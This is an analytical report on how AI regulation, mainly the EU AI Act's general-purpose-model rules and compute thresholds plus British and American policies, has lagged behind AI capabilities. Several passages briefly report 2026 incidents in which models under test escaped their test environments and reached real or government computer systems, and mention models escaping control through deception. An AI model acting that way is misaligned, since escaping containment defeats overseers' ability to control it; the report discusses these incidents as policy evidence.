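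Uuk calls this story incomplete. Critics had identified the gap more than a year before ChatGPT, and the Council was already working on it. In Uuk's view, ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore", and the institutions then did what a legislature should do when the facts change.

The dates support Uuk's account of who knew what. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Council adopted its position on 6 December, too soon for the chatbot to have inspired it. Detailed duties for the developers of foundation models came only with Parliament's text of June 2023, which Gstrein and colleagues describe as the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. Uuk accepts that the urgency created by ChatGPT shaped that text. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have contained something on general-purpose AI, though perhaps much less.

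The surprise was also avoidable, because the Commission's assumption about the form of AI was already doubtful when officials made it. In 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could translate, summarise and write computer code, and had begun to offer other companies access to it. Outsiders pointed out the gap in the Commission's draft within four months. Officials could not easily have known how quickly the public would take up such models, which made the mistake much more serious after the draft was published.

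A better judgment would almost certainly have changed the proposal, since legislators changed it as soon as enough of them understood the problem. The evidence for this is much stronger than in the British patent case, where ministers had other reasons for not changing the law.

Both accounts understate the role of luck. ChatGPT appeared while the draft was still open, so legislators could add new rules without starting again. If they had finished in the summer of 2022, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment to a law that had just passed, and under its original plan the first full review would have come five years after the law began to apply. But the estimate of €100–500 million does not cover the new duties, because officials made it before anyone proposed them.

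The estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of applications would be high-risk is hard to check now, because a chatbot with many uses could count as one application or as many. Even an accurate percentage would be little help in judging the risk from one model that many applications share.

### Models that are still under test

The 2021 draft also assumed that an AI system becomes a concern for regulators when a company puts it on the market. This assumption too comes from product law, which lets a manufacturer build dangerous prototypes in its workshop because customers cannot buy them. The Act therefore covers AI systems that companies sell, put into service or use. Gstrein and colleagues note that the final definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping.

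In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported incidents in which models being tested had reached real computer systems outside the test. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) found that lawyers and officials disagree about what the office can do in such cases.

The Commission thinks it has the powers it needs. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", which runs from the main training run until the provider retires the model. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May 2026. Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for Parliament, agrees that the AI Office has enough legal power but says it lacks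 resources and political backing. But the strongest power he lists is to restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less sure. Gori calls the Act "product legislation" and says there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also sees a practical weakness. If the Office acts against a model, its provider can reply that it has shut that model down and is now using another. Pandit would like regulators to specify what they could demand to prevent the next incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the safety problem.

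Separating duties from remedies resolves part of the disagreement. A duty to manage risk can sensibly start during training, because a provider that waits until release may find a fault too late to fix it. But an order to withdraw a model does nothing if customers never had it. The Commission's reading is therefore easier to defend for a model that its developer later sells in the EU than for one that stays in the laboratory. Unreleased models matter more as the leading companies keep stronger models for their own use.

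In July 2026 the EU made the AI Office solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority, a body that polices products on sale. The change does little to clarify what the Office may do about a model that is not for sale.

In 2021 it was reasonable to regulate AI from the point at which it reached the market. Renda and colleagues had warned that risks could arise during design and development, but they meant faults such as biased training data, which cause harm once people use the product. A model was unlikely to be able to harm outsiders before its release until developers began building systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The officials' judgment on this point went out of date, whereas their neglect of general-purpose models was a mistake from the start.

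### Why the high-risk rules will start late

The rules for high-risk systems, which were central to the 2021 proposal, do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many were due to start. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

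In the recitals, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose, legislators blamed the delay on the late arrival of technical standards and guidance, and on national governments' slowness in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, for example, and a standard tells a company how to measure and prove that accuracy. Legislators wrote that compliance would cost far more than expected without standards. They did not cite any advance in what AI can do as a reason for the delay.

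Legislators did mention such changes elsewhere in the same law. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, and for this ban they cited "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption. Even here, the change was mostly in how widely people use such systems, which legislators stress in the recitals. The Commission already knew about deep fakes in 2021, when it proposed little more than a duty to label them.

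*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) notes that politicians also defended the Omnibus as a way to simplify the law and protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give the EU more time. If so, pressure from business may have mattered as much as missing standards. Neither explanation concerns AI's abilities. The timetable failed because legislators misjudged how quickly standards bodies and 27 governments would work, so the delay is not an example of an outdated assumption about AI capabilities.

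The delay does give the remaining assumptions more time to go out of date. Companies will not have to apply the rules on recruitment software until more than six and a half years after the Commission published its impact assessment. Legislators also confirmed that a type of system on the market before the new date can generally stay on sale without meeting the requirements, unless its design changes significantly. A company that keeps selling the same recruitment software can therefore avoid rules that would apply to a competitor's newer and perhaps safer product.

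## Why do thresholds based on computing power go out of date?

When EU legislators agreed on rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, there was no generally accepted test of a model's overall ability. They therefore used training computation as a proxy, and presumed that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP posed systemic risk. American officials had set a similar threshold, at 10²⁶ FLOP, a few weeks earlier. A model just above the EU's threshold was close to the frontier in 2023 but is far behind it today.

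### Why lawmakers chose to count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes the practical advantages of this measure. A developer has to reserve chips and plan its training run, so it can usually predict the total computing power one to three weeks before the main run begins. A regulator can therefore hear about a powerful model before anyone has used it. The total also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold puts the burden on companies that can afford it and spares small ones. The cloud companies that rent out chips could also help a regulator check the figure without learning how the model works.

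Such a check does not require the number of parameters or tokens. It uses the hardware instead:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed achieved

Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Developers typically achieve 20 to 60 per cent of the peak. At 40 per cent, a cluster of that size performs about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and passes 10²⁵ FLOP in 18 days. In July 2024 the AI company xAI became the first to put 100,000 of the same chips in one cluster. At the same efficiency, that cluster would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in three days.

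A model's abilities are related to the computation used to train it, but only loosely. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and in a sample of 231 models, those trained with more computation generally predicted text better. Erben and colleagues add that total training computation helps to predict a model's average performance over many tasks, but is unreliable for any single task. A regulator concerned about one ability, such as breaking into computer networks, therefore learns little about it from the FLOP count.

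### Two American lines that disappeared

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The first model known to have passed 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, released the next month, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models.

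In its last days the Biden administration used the same threshold of 10²⁶ in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls on advanced chips and the most powerful models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before companies had to start complying. Trump's officials objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with friendly countries. They did not argue that the threshold was out of date, so neither repeal is evidence of whether it would have become so. Some state laws still use the threshold, together with a test of the developer's revenue.

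### How fast a fixed line falls behind

Between 2018 and 2024 the computing used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. If the largest training runs kept growing at that pace, a line fixed in December 2023 would have to rise by a factor of

4³ = 64 to 5³ = 125

by December 2026 to keep its place relative to the frontier. The EU's threshold would now be somewhere between 6.4 × 10²⁶ and 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Six months of growth multiplies the largest run by √4 to √5, or about two, so even a committee that met twice a year would have to double the number at every meeting.

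This trend is hard to confirm because most developers no longer publish their totals. The largest known model of December 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Grok-3, fourteen months later, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶, a ninefold increase where the trend would have given five- to sevenfold. Spending is a rougher check for later years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. Some of this pays for running models for customers, but a dollar also buys more computation each year, so a 64- to 125-fold increase is plausible, though nobody outside the companies has measured it.

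In December 2023, the EU's computing threshold was one-fifth of the largest known training run. If the largest runs have kept growing at the same rate, the threshold would now be between 1/320 and 1/625 of the largest.

### Too many models above the line

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It will always be above the EU's current threshold, however ordinary its capabilities become, and so will any new model trained with as much computing power. As chips improve and budgets grow, more companies can afford to train such models.

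Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to forecast how many will. They started with the growth of all computing used for AI, for which they had one estimate of 3.4-fold a year and another of 6.3-fold. They trusted the lower one more and gave it three times the weight:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

They then assumed that 40 per cent of this computing power would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen since 2017. Over that period, about 90 per cent went to models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, such as the largest model's share of the computing power.

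| Median forecast (90 per cent range) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

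The last row describes a *relative threshold*, which moves with the largest training run to date. That row counts only one year's new models, whereas the other rows are running totals, so the gap between 165 and 15 exaggerates the difference. On the median forecasts, about 48 new models would pass the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ in 2028, about three times as many as would pass the relative one, and the number would keep growing.

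Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023 and found that the true counts fell within its predicted ranges. They call this considerable evidence, but they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years, so it was bound to do fairly well. They also had very little data, in some cases six points for a quantity that strongly affects the result. Their database covers only notable models, such as those that many researchers cite or more than a million people use each month, which tends to make the counts too low. The counts could also be too high, because they include some models that will never be on sale in Europe, as well as video generators, which may not be general-purpose models under the Act. None of these problems changes the main conclusion, because even the bottom of the range for 2028 is more than four times the number of models in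 2024.

The counts to date are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Later reports of Epoch AI's figures conflict. In April 2026 the website Tech Jacks Solutions reported a count of 12 from Epoch AI's database, and a few weeks later the site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave a figure of more than 30. The count of 12 cannot cover all models, since Epoch AI had already named 33. Epoch AI's own list is the better guide and fits the forecast for the end of 2025, though it is now well over a year old.

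For many of those 33 models, the developer published too little for Epoch AI to calculate the computing directly, so its researchers estimated it from the model's scores on standard tests. When they tried this on models whose totals they knew, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Claude 3 Opus, with an estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵, might really belong below it. The method also reverses the reasoning behind the law, which uses computing as a stand-in for ability because legislators could not measure ability directly.

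A month after Kumar and Manning published their forecast, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, and more than 200 by 2030. The agreement is reassuring about the method but not about the data, because both forecasts rely on the same database. Erben and colleagues, who include Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, also used that database. Their predictions for the number of models above 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 to 2,007, a range that would hardly help a regulator decide how many staff to hire.

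### Strong models below the line

A threshold that covers too many models can also miss some that matter, because developers keep finding better algorithms and training data and so need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the best-known example. It reported that its model V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

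6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with extra training in reasoning, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests in mathematics and programming. According to Erben and colleagues, the extra stage took about 20 per cent of R1's computing. The total would therefore be about 4.1 × 10²⁴, still less than half of what the presumption requires.

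R1 illustrates a wider change in how developers improve models. In 2023 most of the gains came from *pre-training*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since got more out of later stages, which teach the model to solve problems and follow instructions and can greatly improve its abilities with relatively little computation. They have also let models reason for longer before answering. That computation happens when someone uses the model, so it isn't counted in the training total. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that by November 2026 the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

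It can also be hard to decide which operations to include in the total. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and combines them into one. The total could be 10²⁶ FLOP, the sum, or 10²⁵, the largest single part. Erben and colleagues prefer the largest part, because combining old abilities does not necessarily create new ones, but they admit that a company could hide computing this way. They would also leave out the computing used to generate artificial training data, because a developer can reuse the data for other models. The recitals of the AI Act, however, list generating such data among the activities that count. Any rule about what to count gives developers a reason to prefer the techniques it leaves out.

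Raising the threshold would exempt more ordinary models but also miss more of the strong ones, and lowering it would do the opposite. The better choice depends on the threshold's purpose. Officials should raise it as the largest training runs grow if they want to learn early about the next generation of models, but lower it as algorithms improve if they want to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability. The Act mostly fits the first aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

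Erben and colleagues take the same side. They would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and leave abilities that have become cheap to reproduce to other kinds of regulation. They also argue that society may have learned to cope with an ability by the time it spreads, for instance because defenders have AI too. Covering so few models keeps the workload manageable, but the threshold then no longer serves as a measure of danger. An ability that was alarming in a frontier model does not become harmless because a smaller company can now reproduce it at a tenth of the cost, and it may be more worrying if that company has fewer safety staff.

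### Three ways to move the line

Erben and colleagues compared three ways of keeping a threshold up to date. One is an automatic rule that sets the threshold at, for example, a tenth of the largest known training run. It would update without anyone having to act, but a company planning a model would not know whether the rules would apply by the time the model was finished. The threshold could move abruptly. Grok-3's release would have raised it from 5 × 10²⁴ to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exempting GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the best-known models of the previous year. A company could also reveal or conceal the size of a training run to shift the threshold for its competitors. And the rule would not account for better algorithms, because it depends only on the size of training runs.

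Regular reviews, once or twice a year, would let officials consider abilities and risks as well as size, and would give companies notice of any change. But developers would know the dates and could time their training runs and disclosures around them. And if a breakthrough came just after a review, officials would not consider it until the next one.

The third method is continuous assessment by a permanent body of experts, which could change the threshold whenever the evidence justified it. This is the most expensive method because the body would have to employ people who understand how developers train frontier models. Companies might also suddenly become subject to the rules, and developers could still try to influence the body by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues still tentatively prefer this method, because staff who follow the technology every day are more likely to notice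 when the relationship between computing power and capabilities is changing. In practice, they would combine the methods. In their summary, they recommend reviews twice a year, with the option of an extra one after an unexpected development.

They also recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ immediately, but this figure would also have gone out of date quickly. On Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, only two of the 25 models with a numerical estimate were above 10²⁶, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, though a few without estimates may have been as well. That is probably fewer than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues wanted to cover. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, there would be 24 by the end of 2026, which is too many, so a fixed threshold could have met the target for perhaps a year.

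The study says in a footnote that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models such as o1 and R1 appeared. Only DeepSeek had published details of how it trained such a model, so much of the study's guidance drew on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. The European Commission (2025) announced the study in October 2025. If expert advice on thresholds lasts about a year, the study's advice was probably out of date before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026.

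### What the Commission has done with its power

Legislators expected the threshold to go out of date. Under Article 51(3) of the Act, the European Commission is to change it by *delegated act*, a measure that alters details of a law without sending the whole law back through Parliament and the Council. Either institution can still block the change, normally within three months. This process is much faster than an ordinary amendment, and the Commission cites the threshold as an example of how the Act can keep up with technology.

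The wording leaves the Commission a lot of freedom. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission therefore has a duty to amend them, but no deadline for deciding whether a change is necessary. The article gives two examples of developments that might justify one. Algorithmic improvements tend to be a reason to lower the thresholds, since strong models then need less computing, while more efficient hardware tends to be a reason to raise them, since it makes large training runs cheaper.

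So far nearly all the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. On Epoch AI's estimates, two models by the French company Mistral took 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would free both from the presumption. Support for a revision was not only commercial, since the experts who favoured one included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of AI. These experts also favoured giving companies a way to rebut the presumption.

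The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note lowered the priority of work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which the Commission would need for strong models below the threshold. By April the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) warned that the rules were about to become enforceable with a threshold based on 2023 technology.

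The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the EU AI Act in July 2026 but left the threshold at 10²⁵, where it has stayed in the three years since the political deal on the Act. The European AI Board, where national governments discuss the Act, met on 18 November, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no new threshold in its account of the meeting.

There are reasonable arguments for waiting to change a threshold. Companies want to know which rules will apply to a model before they spend months training it, and a regulator that has only just gained the power to fine them may prefer not to change the scope of its rules at the same time. The safety incidents of 2026 probably also made it harder to argue for exempting models from scrutiny. In November, campaign groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders asking them to build the capacity to check the computing power that companies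 declare. Without such checks, regulators would still have to rely on companies' own figures, even with a more accurate threshold.

The Commission has kept the threshold and explained how companies can contest its effect. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it, and lets the provider argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk. Guidelines of July 2025 confirm that this argument can rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This softens the effect of an old threshold, since the maker of an ordinary model can ask for an exemption. But officials have to examine each case, so their workload grows as more models pass the threshold.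 A provider that gives notice before training also has no finished model to test, so it can only compare its plans with existing models.

For strong models below the threshold, the Act relies on the Commission to act first. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, and neither depends on a FLOP count. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. However, the Commission's pages on this power describe it in general terms and do not name any model designated for its capabilities.

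## Which other British and American policies expected AI to stay limited?

The EU wrote its judgments about AI into law and then had to keep the law up to date, while British and American officials more often used theirs as reasons not to regulate yet. People may not notice when the judgment behind a decision to wait goes out of date, because no legal clause looks wrong as a result. Four policies made between 2016 and 2024 assumed some limit on what AI could do or what form it would take.

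| Policy | Capability assumption | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, October 2016 | AI as capable as humans is very unlikely before 2036 | Adapt existing regulation where necessary | After seven years, a president put duties on developers of the most capable models. His successor revoked them |
| British white paper, March 2023 | Regulators can manage AI through its uses | No new law at first | Ministers accepted the case for binding duties after 11 months, but there was still no such law in December 2026 |
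| Online Safety Act, October 2023 | Online content comes from users or websites | Duties for services that host content or search for it | In 2026 Parliament let ministers add more chatbots. They plan to do so in 2027 |
| US report on open models, July 2024 | AI agents cannot yet do complex tasks alone | Monitor open models without restricting them | No general restriction by late 2026 |

### The White House forecast of 2016

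In 2016, the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In a covering letter, two of the president's advisers called it "very unlikely" that machines would match humans' general intelligence within 20 years. The council expected *general AI*, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, to be "at least decades" away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

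Officials had held five workshops and received 161 written responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, reproduces some of the responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The AAAI, a scientific society for AI, told the White House that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Another professional group said superintelligence was decades away and might never come.

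The council's footnotes and survey evidence were less reassuring. Experts' predictions for the arrival of general AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away. In a survey of AI researchers that the council cited, half gave at least an even chance of general AI by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with calling it very unlikely by 2036. The council also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than coin flips.

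The council had some reason for caution, because AI researchers had often promised too much. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted that computers would beat humans at chess within ten years, but it took 40. However, the council also recorded that recent progress had surprised experts. On a well-known test of image recognition, the best system's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015.

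For products such as cars and drones, the council recommended starting with existing regulation and adapting it if necessary. Most respondents had wanted this too, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016). The council argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. It said the government should work on current problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on later ones.

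The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, disagreed the following month. The council had relayed a comparison between AI and mobile computing, but Hibbard compared AI instead with the evolution of the human brain. He argued that the underestimate was "driving weak recommendations about transparency and openness", and wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. This is a good reply because it identifies a policy that would have been much more worthwhile if AI was going to matter a great deal.

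Later events support Hibbard on this point. The council had warned that officials would find it harder to monitor progress if competition made companies secretive, and most developers have since stopped publishing how much computing they use for training. A duty to disclose might have kept that information public. But Congress would probably have seen little reason to impose one in 2016, even if it had shared Hibbard's view of the distant future.

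The council did ask how the government would know that general AI was approaching. Researchers suggested several milestones. One was a single method that could do work that had previously needed different methods. Another was *transfer learning*, in which a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian. OpenAI's GPT-3 could do much of this by 2020. A third, a robot that does all routine housework as well as a person, depends on both robotics and AI. The council recommended that a federal subcommittee monitor such milestones and report to senior officials. But it didn't tie any policy change to a milestone, so nobody had to act when AI reached one.

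Federal policy changed with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which lasted less than 15 months. The order defined a model as dangerous if, among other things, it could escape human control through deception. The council had told policymakers not to dwell on a similar possibility.

It is too early to say whether the forecast was wrong. Only half of the 20 years have passed, and general AI would need human ability across the full range of cognitive tasks, which even the proof that Anthropic's model found in 2026 does not show. Some forecasters now expect general AI well before 2036. Even if they are right, officials may have judged the odds sensibly in 2016, since very unlikely things sometimes happen. Their technical reasoning has held up much less well. The council thought it "infeasible" to generalise one narrow system because every application seemed to need its own methods,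 but general-purpose models disproved that within about four years.

### Why Britain waited, and why it is still waiting

British ministers expected AI to keep advancing. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said that language models had developed "beyond expectations" over the previous four years. Ministers nevertheless left AI to existing regulators, who would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, without any new law. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles at a later date, unless regulators were already applying them well.

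British ministers assumed that the risk from AI depended on how it was used. They thought a chatbot summarising an article posed a different risk from the same chatbot giving medical advice, which a medical regulator could deal with. The European Commission had reasoned in much the same way in 2021, although, unlike the British, it wanted a new law.

In an earlier policy paper, published in 2022, the British government had proposed only a small body to coordinate the regulators. Businesses and campaign groups asked for more, so ministers promised central teams to look out for new risks and check whether the framework still suited what AI could do. They also published an impact assessment and took evidence on it during the consultation that followed.

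DSIT's consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), came out in February 2024, 11 months after the white paper. In it, ministers accepted that highly capable general-purpose systems challenged a framework that regulated AI according to its use. They made a case for binding requirements on the few companies developing such systems, and wrote that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured".

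They still thought it right to wait. They argued that a government which acts before it understands the risks and the remedies will lose some of the benefits of AI and be "unable to adapt quickly to emerging risks". In the white paper they had also said that rigid requirements could hold back innovation. An early law can lock in a mistake, because officials must enforce the wrong rule while they try to persuade Parliament to change it. On this view, voluntary commitments and guidance are safer at first, because a department can rewrite them in weeks.

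There is good evidence for this argument. EU legislators had to add a second set of rules to the AI Act before it became law, and the Act's computing threshold is still at its 2023 level. But British ministers did not say how anyone would know that understanding had "matured", so no finding could oblige them to stop waiting. Their understanding also depended on the companies, and a government that waits for better evidence may first need a law to obtain it. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, relies on voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that this does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident.

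Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. By September 2026 a government spokesperson was warning against assuming that the existing framework "will always be sufficient as AI capabilities develop", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Conservative ministers had said nearly the same thing in February 2024. In October 2026, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

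That month ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November the Commons committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to halt a model's release or any duty to report incidents. The committee noted that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, had broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

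In an interview on 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the interview followed a week of warnings from the prime minister and the intelligence service MI6. Reynolds also opposed compulsory independent testing, according to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026). His opposition is compatible with the October clause, because a power that ministers may choose to use is weaker than a duty to have every advanced model tested, but the two point in different directions.

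*UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Reynolds giving a new reason for waiting. The best models come from the United States and then, after a delay, from China, and he said a British law that cut off the country's access to them "would be counterproductive". In 2024 ministers were waiting until they understood the risks, so better understanding would have brought a law closer. Better understanding does not remove the fear of losing access, and that fear grows as models become more capable, because Britain would lose more by going without them. The Commons committee also recognised that most of the leading developers are beyond Britain's reach, but still recommended legislation along with an international convention.

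The white paper's assumption about AI's form was official policy for less than a year before ministers recognised the problem, but almost three years later there was still no law. A better judgment about AI in 2023 might have led the Conservatives to pass one, but it would probably not change the decision today, because the current government gives a different reason for holding back.

### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

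Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect people from illegal content and children from some other harmful material. Its main duties fall on search services and services where users share content with one another. Legislators assumed that these services pass on content that comes from somebody else, such as a user who posts a picture or the owner of a website.

When ministers introduced the bill in March 2022, this described nearly every large online service, and few people would have thought it needed evidence. But Parliament finished the bill in October 2023, almost 11 months after the release of ChatGPT. A chatbot can write harmful text itself and show it to one person in private. During those months, EU legislators were rewriting the AI Act to deal with general-purpose models.

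As a result, the Act treats chatbots differently depending on how they work. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), an announcement by Britain's culture department (DCMS), explains that the Act covers a chatbot if it searches the internet or lets users share content, but not if it generates its own answers without searching the live internet and has no way to share them. The providers of two chatbots that pose a similar risk can therefore have different legal duties.

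Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, ran into this problem in 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to create sexualised images. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over the images, because X is a service where users share content, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), eight in 10 children and about two-thirds of adults in the UK use chatbots, and both groups turn to them for companionship. In 2016 Hibbard predicted that people would adopt talking machines as "constant, intimate companions".

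The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to close the gap. On 8 December they began a seven-week consultation on how to use it, and they intend to put regulations before Parliament in 2027, more than three years after the original Act. Companies covered by the rules would have to assess how likely their chatbots are to generate illegal material, and then reduce that likelihood. Ofcom could fine companies that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

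A more accurate picture of AI would almost certainly have changed the Act. Ministers now want consistent protection from illegal content, and they say the Act treats some chatbots differently because of how the services work, not for any policy reason. Much of the delay was avoidable, since anyone could try a chatbot while the bill was still before Parliament. The government seems to have learned something from this, because the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, as well as tools that act on a user's behalf. However, the proposals concern illegal content, so they would probably not cover a chatbot that encourages a lonely child to depend on it without producing anything illegal.

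### America's plan to monitor open models

A developer can keep a model on its own computers or publish the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the developer publishes them, anyone can download the *open-weight* model, change it and run it privately, and the developer cannot take it back. Biden's October 2023 order asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict the publication of weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, requested comments in February 2024 and received 332.

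In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* advised against restricting open model weights for the time being. It concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It said models were "evolving too rapidly" for anyone to judge whether the extra risks of openness outweighed the benefits. The report favored counting only *marginal* risk, the danger that open models add to what closed models and older technologies already make possible.

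Officials wrote in a footnote that AI agents could not do complex or open-ended tasks independently. They said this limited the harm agents could do by escaping human control, and that it was too early to discuss such risks in depth. This was a fair description of the agents of 2024, which were unreliable even at well-defined tasks. Two years later, companies were reporting that models under test had reached real computer systems.

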